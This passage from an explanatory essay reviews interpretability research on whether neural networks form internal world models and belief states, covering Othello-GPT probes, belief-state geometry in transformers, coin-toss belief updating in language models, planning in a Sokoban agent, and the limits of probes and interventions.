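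A model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it off the output either. It is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way the model implies. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive reviews when it was fixed at one. The neuron is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but an incomplete one, since mood alone doesn't determine the next character. A model is *local* if it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at most local models in general-purpose systems.

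These conditions partly answer the objection that the probe may be computing the board itself. A powerful enough probe could learn to do this from any record of the moves, even one scrambled by an untrained network. But in the control, the same type of probe was wrong 26% of the time on an untrained network, which shows that this didn't happen in Othello-GPT.

But the control doesn't show what information a simple probe adds. In the tiger problem, a probe fitted to the growl counter could return exactly the right beliefs, even though the information about the accuracy of the agent's hearing would be in the probe, not in the counter.

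### Belief states in transformers

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, so there is nothing to be uncertain about. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues instead used sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. If there are three hidden states, a belief about the current state is three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the correct beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest, and when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the mapped points collapsed to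 the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, every belief gives different probabilities for the next symbol. A network that predicts the next symbol correctly therefore already has the belief in its output, so the belief state found inside it is arguably not emergent. A better test would use beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

Suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts at an unknown point. If the first two symbols are 01, the next is the random bit and the one after that is a 0. If the first two are 10, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is a 1 with probability 0.75. The observer's beliefs in these two cases give the same prediction for the next symbol, but merging them would lose information about later symbols.

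Shai and colleagues ran the test with a process that produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). They had to combine the activations of all layers to find this, because the last layer had dropped distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. So the network had kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

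A Bayes filter computes each belief from the previous one, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel, so it can't run the filter step by step. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes what transformers trained on Mess3 do instead. Attention, which gathers information from earlier positions, starts with the belief an observer would have without any data and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one network, each step back multiplied the size of the correction by about 0.55. The sum gives a different fractal from the correct one, and the next part of the network transforms it into nearly the right shape. The network thus approximates the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes without using the rule to update them.

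A belief about many things at once can also be too large to represent in full. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of symbols. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations.

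The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer who sees an improbable symbol should now suspect noise, which changes what the symbol implies about all five processes together. Keeping a separate belief about each process therefore loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training. At that stage they resembled Ana, who had one probability for rain and another for a train strike but none for both happening together. When there was a lot of noise, the networks later used more dimensions and predicted better.

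### From toy processes to language

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to compare a network's internal state with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known hidden variable. Jerpelea pushed a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it generated fairly ordinary text. From each token (a word or part of a word) to the next, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text.

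A linear map from the smaller network's activations accounted for 49% of the variation in the correct belief about the hidden variable. The figure was 41% for a control network whose training text jumped between the same eight directions in no particular order, so most of the match comes from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words. The network's average activations for the eight directions are better evidence that it had learned how the variable moves. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. In the control networks, it fitted no better than a typical order.

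Researchers studying a language model trained on real text can only search for patterns that look like beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) found 13 candidate groups of features in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each group seemed to represent a mixture of three or four alternatives, such as first, second and third person. In five groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed the same test. Levinson presents these results as preliminary evidence.

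A network can make a correct prediction without having a correct belief state. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If that toss lands heads, the first person should raise the estimate to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to test nine language models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, added new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses carried the same weight as the old belief, which should be 64 in both cases.

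The record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model, and the summary was worth between 9 and 151. The largest model's figures were no closer to 64 than the smallest model's. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the figures moved to between 58 and 67, and the answers followed the written counts even when these were wrong.

The researchers conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and re-read the text to work out how strong that evidence is. This affects what counts as a language model's agent state. The model carries the whole conversation from one step to the next, so its state contains all the information needed to form a correct belief, as a recording of the growls would in the tiger problem. But the models don't reliably form the right belief from that record unless they write down the intermediate result.

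### Planning, and agents with a simulator

An agent that chooses actions might develop a transition model even if nobody trains it to have one. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for signs of this in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Using linear probes, they predicted from the agent's activations which way it would later step onto each square and which way it would push a box off that square. The agent formed these plans over several rounds of internal computation, and altering them changed its route. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

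This is evidence that the agent predicts the results of its own future moves and uses the predictions. A full transition model would also cover moves the agent doesn't intend to make, and probes for the agent's plan don't test that. The agent's model could be accurate mainly for the actions it tends to take, like MuZero's.

The evidence about transitions in Othello-GPT is weaker. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. Illegal moves also affect how far the activations shift from one move to the next. A detector based on these shifts scores a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing these features makes the network play illegally.

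Another approach is to give an agent a transition model and see whether it helps. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that handle both images and text try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting in the real one. The tasks included Sokoban, finding objects in a house and moving things with a robot arm. With this simulator available, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and had the largest drop in success, from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting reduced success further.

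GPT-5 solved only 6% of its Sokoban puzzles without the simulator, yet used the simulator in just 14% of them when it was available. So it doesn't seem to have ignored the simulator because it could already predict what would happen. According to Qian and colleagues, the models were bad at deciding what to simulate, misinterpreted the results, and often kept replanning without making progress. Newer models have replaced all nine models, so the figures may not hold for current agents. But they show that having an accurate transition model is different from being able to plan with it.

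### One map or many fragments

If a network has a single coherent model, it should make the same predictions after any two histories that lead to the same situation. This condition defines causal states, and Keyon Vafa and colleagues turned it into a test in 2024. Their best-known case is the network that gave directions in Manhattan without a coherent street map. They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. Cao and colleagues report that the version trained on random games treated the same board as the same state, no matter how the game had reached it. But the version trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of this version's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

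Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can be almost perfect at predicting legal moves and at revealing the board to a probe while mainly memorising statistical patterns. The warning is reasonable, but the earlier championship network trained by Li, Hopkins and colleagues was far from perfect on either measure. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and their best probe was wrong about 9% of squares. It was also trained on only about 110,000 games, all played by people who avoided bad moves. Training on such records does little to teach a network what follows from moves that experts never make, much as the five-state model of the reset-and-hold controller contained no information about long runs of holding.

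In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then tested transfer by training it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, which is easy for anyone who knows Newton's law of gravitation. If the network had learned the law from the orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to apply the law elsewhere. Instead, its predicted forces followed formulas that made no physical sense and that changed from one set of examples to another.

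This result is good evidence that the network didn't learn a law it can reuse, but weaker evidence that it learned no model at all. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A network trained only on orbits could have learned something like Kepler's description, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next but doesn't give the force on it. As with the theorems about behaviour, a network need not learn a distinction that its training never tests.

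### What an intervention can establish

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. In Levinson's study, being able to steer the model's text with a group of features did not prove that the group was a real belief. The best candidate group scored 0.42 on the steering test, but one of the random groups scored 0.36, higher than most of the candidates.

An intervention can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it learned to predict numbers with about the right average and spread. As the average changed, the activations moved along a curved path. When the researchers pushed the activations in a straight line from the point for an average of 300 towards the point for 700, the predictions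 reached an average of 500 but became much too spread out. Moving the activations along the curved path largely avoided this problem. Someone who tried only the straight line could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent the average separately from the spread.

Changing a network's answer also does not necessarily give it the belief that would normally produce that answer. In the coin experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues altered the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they made the prediction they would have made after a different record of tosses. Reading sixteen new tosses undid the change, but reading a neutral passage of the same length did not.

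One might further object that intervention tests presuppose the causal model they are meant to find. To flip a disc in Othello-GPT's activations, researchers must assume that the network has a separate variable for each square, that they can set one without disturbing the others, and that the rules of Othello determine what should follow. They are carrying out Pearl's do-operation using a causal model they supplied themselves. They also chose which layers to alter based on what worked best.

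The network could have failed the test by continuing to predict moves for the original board, or by producing nonsense on boards that no game can reach, so the test isn't circular. Its success is evidence that the represented board causally influences the predicted moves.

Whether the network contains a causal model of the game is a separate question. Richens and colleagues warned that assuming good performance under interventions is close to assuming a causal world model, and Othello-GPT's performance here depends on the researchers changing the board for it inside its activations. If someone turned over a disc by hand during a real game, the network's input could not show this, because it is only a list of moves. The experiment shows that the network can work out most of the legal moves once its board has changed, but not that it could update its board after an outside intervention.
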